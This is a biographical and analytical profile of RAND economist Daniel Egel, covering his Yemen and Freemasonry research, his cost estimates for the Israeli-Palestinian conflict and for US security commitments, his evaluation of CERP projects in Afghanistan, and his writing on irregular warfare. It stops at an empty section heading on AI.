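# Daniel Egel: RAND economist on conflict, irregular warfare, economic statecraft and advanced AI

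## Training, field posts and career at RAND

Daniel Egel is an economist who studies conflict, irregular warfare and the use of economic policy for national security. Egel directs the Economic Strategy and Operations Unit (ESOU) at RAND, a US policy research organisation, and is a professor of policy analysis at RAND's graduate school. Egel began in development economics, writing a doctoral dissertation partly about the tribes of Yemen, and joined RAND in 2011. Egel has since studied subjects including military programmes in Afghanistan, jobs for Syrian refugees, the value of US security commitments, economic competition with China and advanced AI.

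### RAND and its sponsors

RAND is a nonprofit that does research for clients and sponsors, including the US government. ESOU belongs to RAND's National Defense Research Institute (NDRI), according to RAND's *Economic Strategy and Operations Unit* page. NDRI is a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), which a private organisation runs to do research for the US government under a long-term contract. This gives agencies a standing pool of analysts they do not have to employ. The Pentagon is NDRI's main sponsor. NDRI's work falls under the National Security Research Division, one of RAND's largest. In May 2026, RAND appointed Anu Narayanan, until then the division's acting director, to lead it (RAND, 2026).

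Sponsorship matters when reading Egel's work. RAND puts its research reports through peer review, and *U.S.-China Economic Competition* (2025), by Almasalkhi, Frank and colleagues and edited by Egel and the economist Howard Shatz, carries a notice that RAND's publications "do not necessarily reflect the opinions" of clients and sponsors. These safeguards do more to protect a study's findings than its choice of questions. ESOU's stated purpose is to help the US government use the country's economic and commercial strengths to advance national security, US interests and prosperity, so its studies will tend to judge a policy by what it does for the United States.

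### Economic statecraft, irregular warfare and advanced AI

Economic statecraft is a government's use of economic tools such as sanctions, export controls, tariffs, investment and aid to pursue foreign policy and security aims. Economic security is the protection of a country's economy, supply chains and technology from disruption or coercion. The two can conflict, since a tariff that puts pressure on a rival may also raise costs for factories at home. Lyngaas, Shatz and colleagues argue in *When Economic Security Meets Economic Statecraft* (2026) that US policy once kept the two apart with little friction but no longer does. They trace the change through five phases, from the measures against terrorist finance after September 2001 to the tariffs of 2025. China's official concept of economic security is broader than the American one and overlaps with other parts of national security. Almasalkhi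 and colleagues report that it has become central to the Chinese Communist Party's legitimacy.

Irregular warfare is conflict pursued mainly through local partners, influence, subversion or resistance movements rather than battles between regular armies. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff earlier defined it as a violent struggle between state and non-state actors for influence over a population, but Garcia and Giordano (2026), in *Irregular Warfare, Part One*, object that it is not always violent. Egel, Robinson and colleagues (2019) use the wider sense in *AI and Irregular Warfare*, applying the term to insurgency, resistance, coercion and subversion below the level of open war between states, including both the fight against the Taliban and Russian disinformation. Much of this work falls to special operations forces, military units trained for tasks such as working with local partners, raids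 and unconventional warfare.

Advanced AI means AI at or beyond the present frontier, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* defines AGI as systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Usage varies even within RAND. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) uses "advanced AI" for both AGI and superintelligence.

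### Education and the dissertation

Egel received a bachelor's degree in biology from the University of Chicago in 2002, then spent two years as a senior research assistant at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The dates come from KrimDok's *Egel, Daniel*, a library record at the University of Tübingen that draws on Egel's RAND web page as of September 2017. Egel received a PhD in economics from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010.

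Egel's dissertation, *Social Institutions and Development*, has three chapters. For the chapter on Yemen, he built a dataset of the country's tribes and used it to study political patronage, the practice of rewarding allies with public money and jobs. He estimated that patronage through the school system accounted for more than 6% of the government's budget.

Another chapter is about the Freemasons, a fraternal society with local lodges, in the United States. Egel found that 19th-century Freemasonry raised school enrolment during and after the spread of the "common school", the publicly funded school of the period. The effect lasted through the growth of high schools from the 1910s to the 1940s, after the society's influence had waned. It was strongest in ethnically and religiously mixed places, and areas with more Freemasons also had higher local taxes. Egel argues that the society helped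 divided communities agree to pay for schools they would share.

Egel found that Freemasons did not tend to migrate to areas that already had public education, which is evidence against the objection that they simply moved to places with good schools. Egel also used enrolment data that tracked places over time to test whether an unmeasured local trait explained the pattern. Freemasons were not randomly assigned to towns, so the strength of the causal claim depends on these checks.

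Egel wrote the remaining chapter with Bryan Graham and Cristine Campos de Xavier Pinto. It presents a statistical method for cases where no single dataset contains every variable a researcher needs. Suppose a government wants to know how a training programme affected participants' earnings. One survey records participants' later earnings, Y, and characteristics such as age and schooling, W. Another records the earnings of non-participants, X, and the same characteristics. Neither survey records what participants would have earned without the training.

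The method fills the gap in two steps. It first gives each non-participant i a weight p_i, with the weights adding up to one, so that the weighted averages of W in that group match the averages among participants. It then computes

effect on participants = average of Y − Σ p_i X_i

where the weighted sum stands in for the earnings that nobody could observe. The estimate has a property called double robustness: as the samples grow it settles on the right value if either one of two modelling assumptions holds, and it does not need both. Egel and the two co-authors compared it with leading alternatives on simulated data and on data from the National Supported Work demonstration, a US employment programme. In an application like this one, the weighting cannot correct for differences that W leaves out. If the participants were also more determined than everyone else, the method would credit the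 programme with the results of their determination.

The weighted sum is a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened under a different policy. Egel's later work on the costs of conflict also depends on counterfactuals, usually built from far less data.

### From Berkeley to RAND

While still a PhD candidate, Egel presented the Yemen chapter in Washington on 2 February 2010, at a seminar listed in the Center for Global Development's *Tribal Diversity, Political Patronage and the Yemeni Decentralization Experiment* (2010). The chapter was also his job market paper, the research that a new economist shows to prospective employers. Few other economists worked on Yemen. When the economist Chris Blattman tried to list them on a blog, he named Egel and could think of nobody else.

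Egel then held a postdoctoral post at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. Egel still listed that affiliation on a version of the Yemen paper dated 8 February 2011, *Tribal Heterogeneity and the Allocation of Development Resources*, and KrimDok lists Egel as starting at RAND as an economist that year. A journal published the Yemen research in 2013 as *Tribal heterogeneity and the allocation of publicly provided goods*, which uses data on more than 4,000 local tribes.

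Before or during these years, Egel also worked as a consultant to Brookings's Middle East Youth Initiative. Salzburg Global's *Daniel Egel*, the oldest surviving biography, mentions this alongside the postdoctoral post. It also describes Egel as a professor at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, so the teaching goes back to early in the RAND career. The school, now the RAND School of Public Policy, dates from 1970 and offers master's and doctoral degrees in policy analysis. It is the only graduate programme in the United States at a policy research organisation, according to the school's *Public Policy Graduate Programs*.

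### Field posts in Yemen, Afghanistan and the countries around Syria

Egel began working with Yemen's Social Fund for Development, an agency that finances local projects across the country, in 2009, before completing the doctorate. Salzburg Global's biography doesn't specify the role, New Levant's *Daniel Egel Ph.D* describes Egel as a consultant, and RAND's biography says "embedded monitoring and evaluation specialist". Such a specialist works inside the organisation, checking whether projects deliver what they promised, such as a finished school or a working well, and whether they change people's lives.

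Egel worked in Afghanistan as an analyst embedded with special operations headquarters. RAND lists the Combined Forces Special Operations Component Command-Afghanistan and its NATO counterpart, the NATO Special Operations Component Command-Afghanistan. Salzburg Global also lists the first, but its second is a Special Operations Joint Task Force-Afghanistan. The two lists may well describe the same deployments, because the task force and the NATO command were closely linked.

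None of the biographies gives dates or daily duties for the Afghan posts. Salzburg Global's biography describes the 2013 journal article as Egel's most recent, which suggests that the deployments it mentions took place by about then, although the page is marked as updated in November 2024. It also says that Egel's RAND research at the time focused on development and stability programmes run by the military, particularly special operations forces. An analyst in such a post works alongside the staff who run the programmes and can observe their work more closely than a researcher in California, but depends on the command under study for access. Both the closeness and the dependence are relevant when reading the Afghan evaluations.

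The work on Syrian refugees had different clients. At a conference in London in February 2016, governments and aid organisations set a goal of 1.1 million jobs for Syrian refugees and their host communities by 2018. According to Forced Migration Review, the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Food Programme (WFP) then organised a joint assessment of how to create those jobs. It covered Syria and five countries that had taken in refugees: Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Turkey.

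*Jobs Make the Difference*, a report by UNDP, ILO and WFP that UNDP released on 5 April 2017, states that Egel "led the overall research effort". Eight national experts carried out the country research. Two international researchers, Shelly Culbertson and Susan Razzaz, each supported the fieldwork and led the analysis for three of the six countries. The team drew on some 120 interviews with people from business, government, charities, donors and international organisations, and about 80 people took part in expert groups that commented on the work in progress. The study was qualitative. It compared obstacles and promising approaches across the six countries, but did not assess whether 1.1 million jobs was feasible or count the jobs created so far. Egel coordinated a comparison based largely on other people's fieldwork, whereas he built the dataset for the Yemen paper alone.

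### Current title and research focus

Sources differ on whether Egel is an "economist" or a "senior economist". The latest dated use of either title is "senior economist", in the byline of an article by Egel and colleagues from 31 October 2019. RAND's undated unit page describes Egel as "an economist at RAND". That page must be newer, because it lists Egel as director of ESOU, a post that neither the 2019 byline nor the 2017 library record mentions. It also lists Jennie Wenger, the unit's associate director, as a "Senior Economist", so RAND still uses the senior title. "Economist" may describe Egel's profession rather than indicate a change of rank. On current evidence, the right description is economist and director of ESOU.

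Egel's account of the research has also changed across the biographies. New Levant's biography is undated too, but its list of projects places it between the other two in time.

| Biography | Likely period | Stated research focus | Work it mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salzburg Global | About 2013 | Whether development and stability programmes work in fragile countries, and the institutions that affect their success | Programmes run by the military, especially special operations forces |
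| New Levant | After 2013, before the ESOU post | Policymaking in fragile and instability-prone countries | Costs of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, counterinsurgency and counterterrorism, the value of US security commitments, the Yemen peace process |
| RAND | Current | The intersection of economics and national security, particularly in US overseas activities | The three field posts |

The older biographies focus on fragile countries and whether outside help does any good there, while the current one focuses on the United States and what it does abroad. This shift already appears in the middle biography, which includes a study of what security commitments are worth to the United States, a subject that has little to do with fragile states. A security commitment is a promise or arrangement by which one state helps to protect another, such as a defence treaty or troops stationed abroad.

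Egel's publications changed focus along with his biographies, which people often rewrite to suit a new post. The 2019 article on AI and irregular warfare responded to a call for ideas from the co-chairs of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body. The volume on China that Egel and Shatz edited, the first in a four-part series, came out in June 2025 and has chapters on supply chains, energy and the rules of world trade.

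## What conflict and security commitments cost

Egel has worked on two large studies that estimate the economic costs of policies that can't be tested by experiment. The first estimates what Israelis and Palestinians lose while their conflict remains unresolved, and the second estimates what the United States would lose by giving up many of its security commitments. Both compare outcomes with a hypothetical alternative, so the results depend as much on the choice of alternative as on the data.

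### Five futures for Israelis and Palestinians

*The Costs of the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict* (Anthony, Egel and colleagues, 2015) compared five possible courses of the conflict from 2014 to 2024 with a continuation of present trends. Egel is the second of eleven authors. Egel, Vaiana and colleagues (2015) also released the *Costs of the Conflict Calculator*, an online tool that lets users change the main assumptions and see how the results change. Egel is its first author, which suggests he had a large part in the modelling. A gift from private donors David and Carol Richards paid for the research. The team interviewed more than 200 people, mostly in the region, but could not get permission to visit Gaza.

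The five scenarios are:

- A two-state solution. Israel and a sovereign Palestinian state reach a settlement, 100,000 settlers leave the West Bank, and restrictions on Palestinian trade and travel end.
- Coordinated unilateral withdrawal. Israel moves 60,000 settlers out of the West Bank, with Palestinian and international cooperation.
- Uncoordinated unilateral withdrawal. Israel acts alone, only 30,000 settlers leave, and Israel pays the whole cost of moving them.
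- Nonviolent resistance. Palestinians press their case at the United Nations and in international courts, boycotts of Israel grow, and Israel responds with fewer work permits and tighter restrictions.
- A violent uprising. Fighting lasts three years, the Palestinian Authority collapses, and Israel has to pay for Palestinian health care, schools and social services.

The team left out a single shared state because their method needs two separate economies to compare, and because they did not think such a state was feasible within ten years.

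The baseline is not peace. Anthony and colleagues took average growth from 1999 to 2013 and ran it forward, which gave Israel a GDP of $439 billion in 2024, up from $295 billion, and the Palestinians $19.9 billion, up from $13.9 billion. Those years include the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising of 2000–2005, and several Israeli military operations. The baseline therefore already contains a good deal of conflict, and the study measures the cost of moving away from it in either direction:

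gain or loss in 2024 = GDP in the scenario − GDP under present trends

The team calculated the first term from a list of costs for each side. Some are direct costs, such as security spending and the wages Palestinians lose when they cannot work in Israel. The others are opportunity costs, meaning production that never happens because of trade barriers, lack of water or nervous investors. The team adjusted each cost for the scenario, converted the change into GDP and added up the results.

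The table gives the changes relative to present trends in billions of 2014 dollars, with the change in GDP per person in brackets.

| Scenario | Israel, 2024 | Palestinians, 2024 | Israel, ten-year total | Palestinians, ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state solution | +22.8 (+5%) | +9.7 (+36%) | +123 | +50 |
| Coordinated withdrawal | −0.2 (0%) | +1.5 (+8%) | −1 | +8 |
| Uncoordinated withdrawal | −4.0 (−1%) | −0.1 (−0.5%) | −22 | −1 |
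| Nonviolent resistance | −15.0 (−3%) | −2.4 (−12%) | −80 | −12 |
| Violent uprising | −45.1 (−10%) | −9.1 (−46%) | −250 | −46 |

The ten-year totals are about five and a half times the 2024 figures because the team phased each change in gradually. If a tenth of the effect arrives in the first year, two tenths in the second and so on, the ten-year total is 5.5 times the final year's effect.

Israel would gain more dollars from a settlement, but the average Palestinian would gain far more as a share of income. Anthony and colleagues see this as one reason the conflict persists, since Israel, the stronger side, has the weaker economic incentive to change course and has learned to manage security in the West Bank at fairly low cost. They also judge that Israel's perceived security risk would stay the same or rise in every scenario. The table puts no dollar value on that risk, so it doesn't show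 on its own that refusing a settlement is irrational.

### From assumption to result

Work permits give the clearest view of the arithmetic. In the two-state scenario, Israel issues 60,000 more permits to Palestinians. The team put a worker's annual pay at about $12,000, from 19.8 working days a month at 175.4 shekels a day and 3.5 shekels to the dollar. They then assumed that each extra dollar adds only 50 cents to GDP:

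60,000 workers × $12,000 × 0.5 = $360 million of Palestinian GDP in 2024

The same formula gives a loss of $180 million when Israel withdraws 30,000 permits, and about $760 million when all 127,000 Palestinian workers lose access in an uprising. The factor of 0.5 is a fiscal multiplier, which measures how much GDP grows when a government spends more. The Bank of Israel's estimate for Israel was 0.7, which would raise the first result to $504 million. A fiscal multiplier is also an odd measure to use for these wages, because pay earned in Israel counts towards Palestinian national income and not GDP. Palestinian households would receive the full $720 million, so the result probably understates what the permits would be worth to the people who got them.

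Permits are a small item. Anthony and colleagues report that opportunity costs matter much more than direct costs in most scenarios. A few assumptions account for most of the opportunity costs. For the Palestinians, the largest is lower trade barriers, which account for $4.3 billion of the $9.7 billion gain from a two-state solution. Nearly all of that $4.3 billion comes from a 2009 economic model by Eltalla and Hens, in which halving the cost of moving goods raised Palestinian GDP by 21%. In an earlier model by Astrup and Dessus, a 15% cut in these costs produced a gain of about 3%, which would scale up to roughly 10% if the costs were halved. Using that figure would reduce the $4.3 billion by about half.

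Instability accounts for $39.2 billion of the $45.1 billion Israel would lose in a violent uprising. The team based this estimate on changes in investment, employment and productivity during the Second Intifada, but acknowledges that the bursting of the high-technology bubble also contributed to Israel's recession in those years. A projection that attributes the whole slowdown to violence will overstate what violence costs.

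Two further choices affect every row. The team treated most items as independent so it could add them up, though in practice more trade would also change investment and jobs. It also used one set of assumptions per scenario and gave no range of uncertainty, so the $123 billion figure is the output of a single set of inputs and has no known margin of error. Anthony and colleagues say plainly that the assumptions drive the results, so the calculator was a sensible response.

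The gains from peace also depend on outside money. The Palestinians' $50 billion gain in GDP over the decade would require about $58 billion in outside investment. Moving 100,000 settlers would cost another $30 billion, based on a rate of $300,000 each that the team took from Israel's 2005 withdrawal from Gaza. The investment could still be worthwhile, since new roads, ports and factories would last beyond 2024. But the table shows what the two parties would gain if others paid, not the net return on a peace agreement.

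### What happened to the baseline

The study's data end in April 2014, before that summer's war in Gaza, and the team noted that events were already drifting from present trends towards their nonviolent resistance scenario. A more important change came in 2020, when the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Morocco agreed to normal relations with Israel without a Palestinian state. The study had assumed that Israel's trade with the Arab world would grow only in the two-state scenario, where it was worth $5.6 billion a year, but some of that gain turned out to be available without a settlement.

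On 7 October 2023, Hamas led an attack on Israel, and war in Gaza followed. The uprising scenario allowed for $1.5 billion of damage to Palestinian property, in line with earlier Israeli operations, but the actual damage ran to tens of billions. Israel shut out most Palestinian workers almost at once, whereas the model removed about 13,000 a year. Nobody can test the 2024 figures against actual GDP, because the scenarios were conditional and the war matched none of them. But the war shows the weakness of basing the worst case on the worst recent experience. The study's broad conclusion, that a return to large-scale violence would be ruinous for Palestinians in particular, has held up much better than its numbers.

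### Do security commitments pay for themselves?

US governments have long defended alliances and overseas bases partly by arguing that a stable world makes Americans richer. Egel, Grissom and colleagues (2016) point out in *Estimating the Value of Overseas Security Commitments* that nobody had proved this empirically. The US Air Force, which had an interest in the answer because it operates many of the bases, asked RAND to find out how much, if at all, the country benefits economically from its commitments.

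Egel is the lead author of the full report, with Adam Grissom, John Godges, Jennifer Kavanagh and Howard Shatz. They examined how US trade varies with US treaties and troop levels abroad. They reasoned that a treaty or a garrison makes war less likely, which makes it safer for companies to build supply chains and sign long contracts. If trade is higher where commitments are stronger, they can use the size of the difference to predict how trade would change if the United States cut back those commitments.

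In *Economic Benefits of U.S. Overseas Security Commitments Appear to Outweigh Costs*, Egel and Shatz (2016) estimate that a large cut in those commitments would cause economic losses three and a half times the gains, which would come chiefly from lower military spending. They deliberately compare the losses from a 50% cut with the gains from an 80% cut, and note that the gains from a 50% cut would probably be smaller. If savings rise in proportion to the size of the cut, a 50% cut would save five-eighths as much as an 80% cut, and the losses would be 5.6 times the gains.

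The obvious objection is that allies may trade with the United States for the same reasons that they became allies. Japan, Germany and Britain are rich, have open economies and share many American interests. They might trade heavily with the United States even if every soldier went home. Cause could also run the other way, with Washington choosing to protect the countries it already trades with. In a simple statistical model that leaves out shared interests, the error looks like this:

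estimated effect of commitments = true effect + (effect of shared interests on trade × how strongly shared interests go with commitments)

Both parts of the bracket are probably positive, so the estimate would be too high.

With losses at 3.5 times gains, a large cut would break even if only about 29% (1/3.5) of the estimated loss were real. With the ratio of 5.6, that threshold falls to about 18%. Shared interests would therefore have to explain more than 70% of the estimated loss before a large cut produced a net gain. That is a comfortable margin, though the ratio doesn't show how much of the loss shared interests actually explain.

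Economists often deal with this problem by following the same pair of countries over time, which removes the effect of anything fixed, such as distance or a common language. The method works less well when several things change at once. Most of the main US defence treaties date from around 1950, when post-war recovery and lower tariffs were also expanding trade among the same countries. Troop levels vary more than treaties do, but they often rise because of a war, which itself disrupts trade.

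Egel and Shatz call their estimate of the losses conservative, and it is conservative about the size of the cuts. That addresses the objection that they biased the comparison in favour of commitments. It does not settle causation, because comparing a smaller cut with a larger one does not separate the effect of a treaty from the effect of the friendship behind it. The safest reading is that commitments could easily be worth more than they cost, but that the ratio of three and a half should not be treated as a measured return.

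The estimate is for halving commitments worldwide, but past changes mostly affected one country or region at a time. The damage could be worse than past experience suggests if many regions became unstable at once, or milder if allies spent more on their own defence and companies found other customers.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that the extent of US overseas bases creates needless cost and danger even for a country that wants to remain the dominant power, and that the bases have become liabilities without a rival like the Soviet Union. This argument points to the risk that a commitment may draw the United States into a war it could have avoided, which is hard to capture in annual trade and budget figures. It does not rebut RAND's trade estimate, but a small chance of a very expensive war could outweigh many years of extra trade. The argument about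 rivals is weaker if China is now such a rival, as much of US policy assumes.

US trade policy has also changed. In 2025 the United States imposed tariffs on imports from treaty allies such as Japan and South Korea, as well as from China. An estimate based on decades when Washington generally encouraged trade with its allies may not apply to a period when it taxes that trade.

### Yemen and jobs for Syrian refugees

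Egel's Yemen research had a firmer basis for comparison because it compared real places. Areas with different mixes of tribes were under one government, so Egel could study how that mix was related to the allocation of publicly provided goods. However, tribal mix is not random, and mixed areas may also differ from others in terrain or distance from a town. His estimate of school patronage also describes the Yemeni state before the Houthi movement seized the capital in 2014. Rival authorities have since governed different parts of the country.

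The UN-backed study of jobs for Syrian refugees did not estimate how many people would have found work without a given policy, so its interviews could not show how many jobs the policy would create. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and many refugees have since gone home, so the part of the study about work inside Syria may now be more useful than the parts about the host countries.

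## Irregular warfare, from Afghanistan to competition with Russia and China

Egel began working on irregular warfare by studying whether the money that US commanders spent on local projects in Afghanistan made those places safer. Egel later joined retired soldiers, diplomats and intelligence officials in arguing more broadly that the United States wins battles but loses wars because its government is badly organised for contests over people's loyalty.

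### Money for local projects in Afghanistan

The Commander's Emergency Response Program (CERP) gave US officers money for relief and reconstruction near their units. The Pentagon started it in Iraq in 2003 and soon extended it to Afghanistan. Congress provided $3.7 billion for the Afghan programme from 2004 onwards, according to *Commander's Emergency Response Program* (2018), an audit by SIGAR, the US watchdog for Afghan reconstruction. Between fiscal years 2009 and 2013, US forces began 45,846 projects worth $1.5 billion, from $10 payments for battle damage to multi-million-dollar infrastructure. About 93% of the projects cost less than $50,000, but transport projects accounted for 43% of the money.

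The programme relied on a chain of effects. A new irrigation canal would provide water for villagers and paid work for some of them. Villagers would then trust the soldiers who had paid for it and tell them about insurgents nearby. Soldiers could then prevent attacks and move around more safely. Any link could fail. For example, a farmer might welcome the canal and still be too afraid of the Taliban to talk.

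In 2012 the Pentagon asked RAND to find out whether this worked. *Investing in the Fight* (2016), by Egel, Ries and colleagues, covers 2010 to 2013. They interviewed nearly 200 officers and noncommissioned officers who had designed and run projects, and collected details of 400 projects. They used precise locations to link projects to what happened nearby, looking at population movements, economic activity and farming for residents, and at intelligence about the enemy, attacks and freedom of movement for coalition forces.

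The team also had data on where US forces were, which matters because troops and money often arrived together. More soldiers might reduce attacks by patrolling, or increase them by giving insurgents more targets. The team therefore compared US operations that used CERP with operations that did not. In its simplest form, such a comparison is:

estimated effect of CERP = change in attacks where troops had projects − change in attacks where troops had none

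Egel and Charles Ries, a former ambassador, presented the findings before the report came out. According to the U.S. Institute of Peace's *RAND Study*, they found that projects improved local economic conditions and security, helped troops build rapport with residents and eventually reduced hostilities. SIGAR summarizes the study more cautiously, saying that projects helped build rapport if officers used them correctly, but that the study's design could not clearly show what they contributed to US strategic goals. These accounts are compatible, because a district can become safer while the wider war goes badly.

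The claim that projects reduced hostilities is harder to establish than the claim about rapport, because commanders did not choose places at random. For example, a commander might spend money in a district with 40 attacks a month and none in a district with 10, and a year later the counts might be 30 and 10. Comparing only the final figures would link the projects to 20 more attacks a month, while comparing the changes would credit them with 10 fewer. The second method is better, but it would still mislead if an offensive had driven the insurgents out or the first count came from an unusually bad month. The error could also run the other way if commanders avoided the worst places because contractors could not work there. Researchers cannot tell from data on troop locations why a commander chose one village over another.

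Greg Adams, a former Special Forces officer who also studied CERP, measured violence with the US military's reports of significant incidents. Soldiers write these reports, so a unit that patrols more may record more attacks even if the district is no more dangerous. Egel and colleagues reduced this problem by using several outcomes, some of which, such as farming, do not depend on patrols. Their interviews have a different weakness, because the officers were judging their own projects, which Afghan residents might have judged differently.

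SIGAR examined a random sample of projects, including 109 completed ones that had cost $50,000 or more, and found that none of the military's files on those 109 recorded whether the project had met its goals. In Marja, in Helmand province, for example, US forces spent $132,000 on solar lights and planned to judge them by traffic, trade at a bazaar and attendance at a school. The files recorded the installation and the payments, but none of those results.

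Special operations forces tried to build security through local defence. In Village Stability Operations, they prepared districts to set up the Afghan Local Police, which armed local men to protect rural areas. The Modern War Institute's *The Rise and Fall of Village Stability Operations in Afghanistan* credits the two programmes with security gains in contested districts, citing research from RAND and by Jon Bate, a Stanford PhD student. It does not attribute the RAND research to Egel. Here too, it is hard to tell whether the programmes caused the gains, because special operations teams did not pick districts at random.

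### Cleveland's memoir and the case for new institutions

*The American Way of Irregular War* (2020), a memoir by retired Lieutenant General Charles Cleveland, examines the gap between local success and national failure. It was published a year before the Taliban retook Kabul. Cleveland spent 37 years in the US Army, mainly in Special Forces, and finished as head of the Army's special operations command. *Three Proposals to Raise the Profile of Irregular Warfare*, a review from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, credits Egel with "research and cowriting". He therefore shares responsibility for the book's analysis, except for the first-person judgements about campaigns and commanders, which are Cleveland's.

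According to RAND's description, *The American Way of Irregular War* argues that the United States has missed its strategic objectives in nearly every military campaign since Vietnam. The memoir attributes this to a lack of concepts, doctrine and agreed knowledge for irregular warfare, and to a government whose structure sets it up to fail in "population-centric" conflicts. In these conflicts, the two sides compete for influence over people through politics, economics, information and law, so a conventional army built to take and hold territory can do so and still lose the population. Cleveland and Egel look to Congress and the president to fix these problems.

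"Nearly every" is a strong claim. The United States achieved its stated aim of driving Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, for example. Missing doctrine also can't explain every failure, because the Army and Marine Corps published a counterinsurgency manual in 2006 and commanders drew on it in Afghanistan. Cleveland and Egel could reply that a manual changes little if the forces and agencies using it are still organised for conventional war.

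Egel had already signed a detailed plan for reorganising them. Cleveland, Crocker and colleagues (2018), in *An American Way of Political Warfare*, called for the United States to coordinate its military, diplomatic, economic, cyber and covert tools, both in war and in peace. Egel is one of five authors, alongside the former ambassador Ryan Crocker. They divide the work among three parts of government:

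- The Defense Department would lead irregular warfare, including counterinsurgency and support for resistance movements.
- The State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) would lead "expeditionary diplomacy", in which diplomats work in places without a strong government or a normal embassy.
- The intelligence agencies would lead covert political action.

Cleveland and colleagues proposed a new national political warfare centre that would study past campaigns, test plans from an adversary's point of view and teach officials, but would not direct operations. They thought its initial cost would be modest and suggested placing it in an existing think tank or setting it up as an independent institution.

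In Pakistan, the US embassy made progress against terrorist safe havens in the tribal areas by coordinating the CIA, the military, diplomats and aid officials, but Washington never backed this with a comprehensive plan. Cleveland and colleagues wanted to fix this kind of problem and took the National Counterterrorism Center as a partial model. The center attracted good staff, and support in Congress helped it overcome resistance from other agencies.

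The plan has two weak points. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025, so the diplomatic part would need rebuilding. The authors also say the United States should not copy methods incompatible with its democracy, yet they adopt a definition of covert political action that includes "distortion of political processes or manipulation of information". The plan would need a clear rule for when a democracy may do this and who decides.

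### Teaching irregular warfare

The Pentagon later set up an Irregular Warfare Center, which partly met the demand for a place to study the subject. In *Mastering Irregular Warfare*, Cleveland, Egel and colleagues (2022) argued that the United States still had not mastered such warfare above the tactical level, that of individual units and engagements. Cleveland and Egel partly blame a lack of focus within the Pentagon, citing former defence secretary Robert Gates's complaint that the armed services were preoccupied with future wars against other states.

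As a remedy, they proposed making the centre answer to senior officials. They pointed to the board of the US Institute of Peace, which included the secretaries of state and defence, and suggested adding the director of the CIA. In March 2025 the White House dismissed most of the institute's board, and the officials who remained on it replaced the institute's president. This exposed a risk in the model, since oversight by cabinet members gives a centre access to power but may take away the independence it needs to criticise a failing campaign.

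In January 2023 the same group, Cleveland, Egel, David Maxwell and Hy Rothstein, argued in *Preparing for strategic competition* that the Defense Department did not give officers the education in irregular warfare that they need. They noted that Michael Sheehan, who also served as the assistant secretary of defence responsible for irregular warfare, had observed more than 30 years earlier that it had "lost its significance as a separate type of conflict".

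Under their proposals, every level of officer schooling, from the basic course to the senior colleges, could include some irregular warfare. Selected officers would study strategy and campaign planning in more depth, and those in relevant specialisms would continue throughout their careers. The services might also teach the subject at their academies and in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at universities. Cleveland and colleagues suggest that irregular warfare may deserve "equal priority" with traditional warfare in military education.

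Greentree and Whiteside (2025) still saw a gap more than two years later and made a similar case for more teaching on irregular warfare. Better education should improve officers' plans and advice, but it has less influence on decisions made above their level. For example, the 2018 paper lists the disbanding of the Iraqi army in 2003 as a likely strategic error, and the civilian head of the occupation gave that order.

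### From insurgents to Russia and China

The argument for using counterinsurgency methods against states with large armies and nuclear weapons is that even these states have good reason to avoid open war with the United States. They can instead weaken its alliances, influence voters or take control of places through local groups. Countering these efforts and fighting an insurgency both require understanding a population, working with partners and competing for legitimacy.

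In 2018, Cleveland and colleagues described how China combines psychological, media and legal pressure in what it calls the "three warfares". They also described how Russia took over Crimea by coordinating unacknowledged military units and local groups with the movements of its regular forces. A government that prepares only for an invasion may recognise such a takeover too late.

Egel's most developed work on rivalry with other states is a study for the US Army, *Strategic Disruption by Special Operations Forces* (Robinson, Heath and colleagues, 2023), which he wrote with seven co-authors. It considers how military campaigns could help the United States achieve its aims without open war. According to SOF News' *Report*, "strategic disruption" means campaigns to delay, degrade or deny an adversary's ability to achieve its core interests through its preferred strategy. The RAND study presents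 it as an option when conventional force is unsuitable or could escalate a conflict.

Suppose Russia hoped to seize a border town in a Baltic country before NATO could respond. Special operations forces could help that country prepare a resistance network in advance, so that Russia could no longer count on a quick and easy takeover. Slowing the takeover would give diplomats and regular forces time to act.

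An article from the Army's special warfare school, SWCS, argues that the concept supplies a planning framework that irregular warfare has lacked. This suggests that the work found an audience, though the school has an obvious interest in a larger role for special operations. Success would also be hard to measure. If Russia never attacks the town, the network may have deterred it, or Russia may never have planned to attack. And a campaign against what a nuclear power regards as its core interests could cause the escalation it is supposed to avoid.

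### Deterrence and the record of irregular methods

Critics can object that working on influence and with local partners takes time from preparing for a conventional war, which would be far more destructive. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 strengthens this objection. Ukrainians resisted in occupied towns, but they also needed artillery, air defence and drones to stop the Russian army. Similarly, a resistance network in Taiwan would not replace the ships and missiles needed to defend it from invasion.

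Cleveland and colleagues argue the reverse, that the United States harmed its readiness for conventional war by relying on conventional forces in places such as Iraq and Afghanistan. They say smaller missions built on local partners would have left more of the army free to train for a major war. This is a good reply on cost, since special operations forces take only a small share of the US defence budget. It is a weaker defence of the proposal to give irregular warfare equal priority in education, because officers have limited time to study.

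A separate 2018 SIGAR study of stabilisation in Afghanistan found that successes in districts rarely outlasted the presence of coalition troops and civilians. It concluded that the US government had greatly overestimated its ability to build and reform Afghan institutions. If the goal was out of reach, better doctrine would not have achieved it. Democracy Digest's *How to Counter Political Warfare* summarises another RAND study, which found that political warfare works poorly where the state using it lacks credibility or leverage with its audience, or where the target society is resilient. The United States would lack that credibility or leverage in China, where the government controls the media.

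Cleveland and colleagues respond by citing successes in Bosnia, Kosovo, Colombia, El Salvador and the Philippines, and in central Africa against the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group. They say that in every case US forces relied heavily on nonconventional methods and worked closely with other agencies. The cases show that failure is not inevitable, but conventional force played a large part in two of them. NATO sent about 60,000 troops to Bosnia and bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over Kosovo. They also argue that Afghanistan went wrong partly because the war became too conventional. If analysts count successes as irregular and failures as conventional, no case can count against the theory. A fairer test would classify each campaign by its methods before looking at how it ended.

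## Economic statecraft, China and advanced AI

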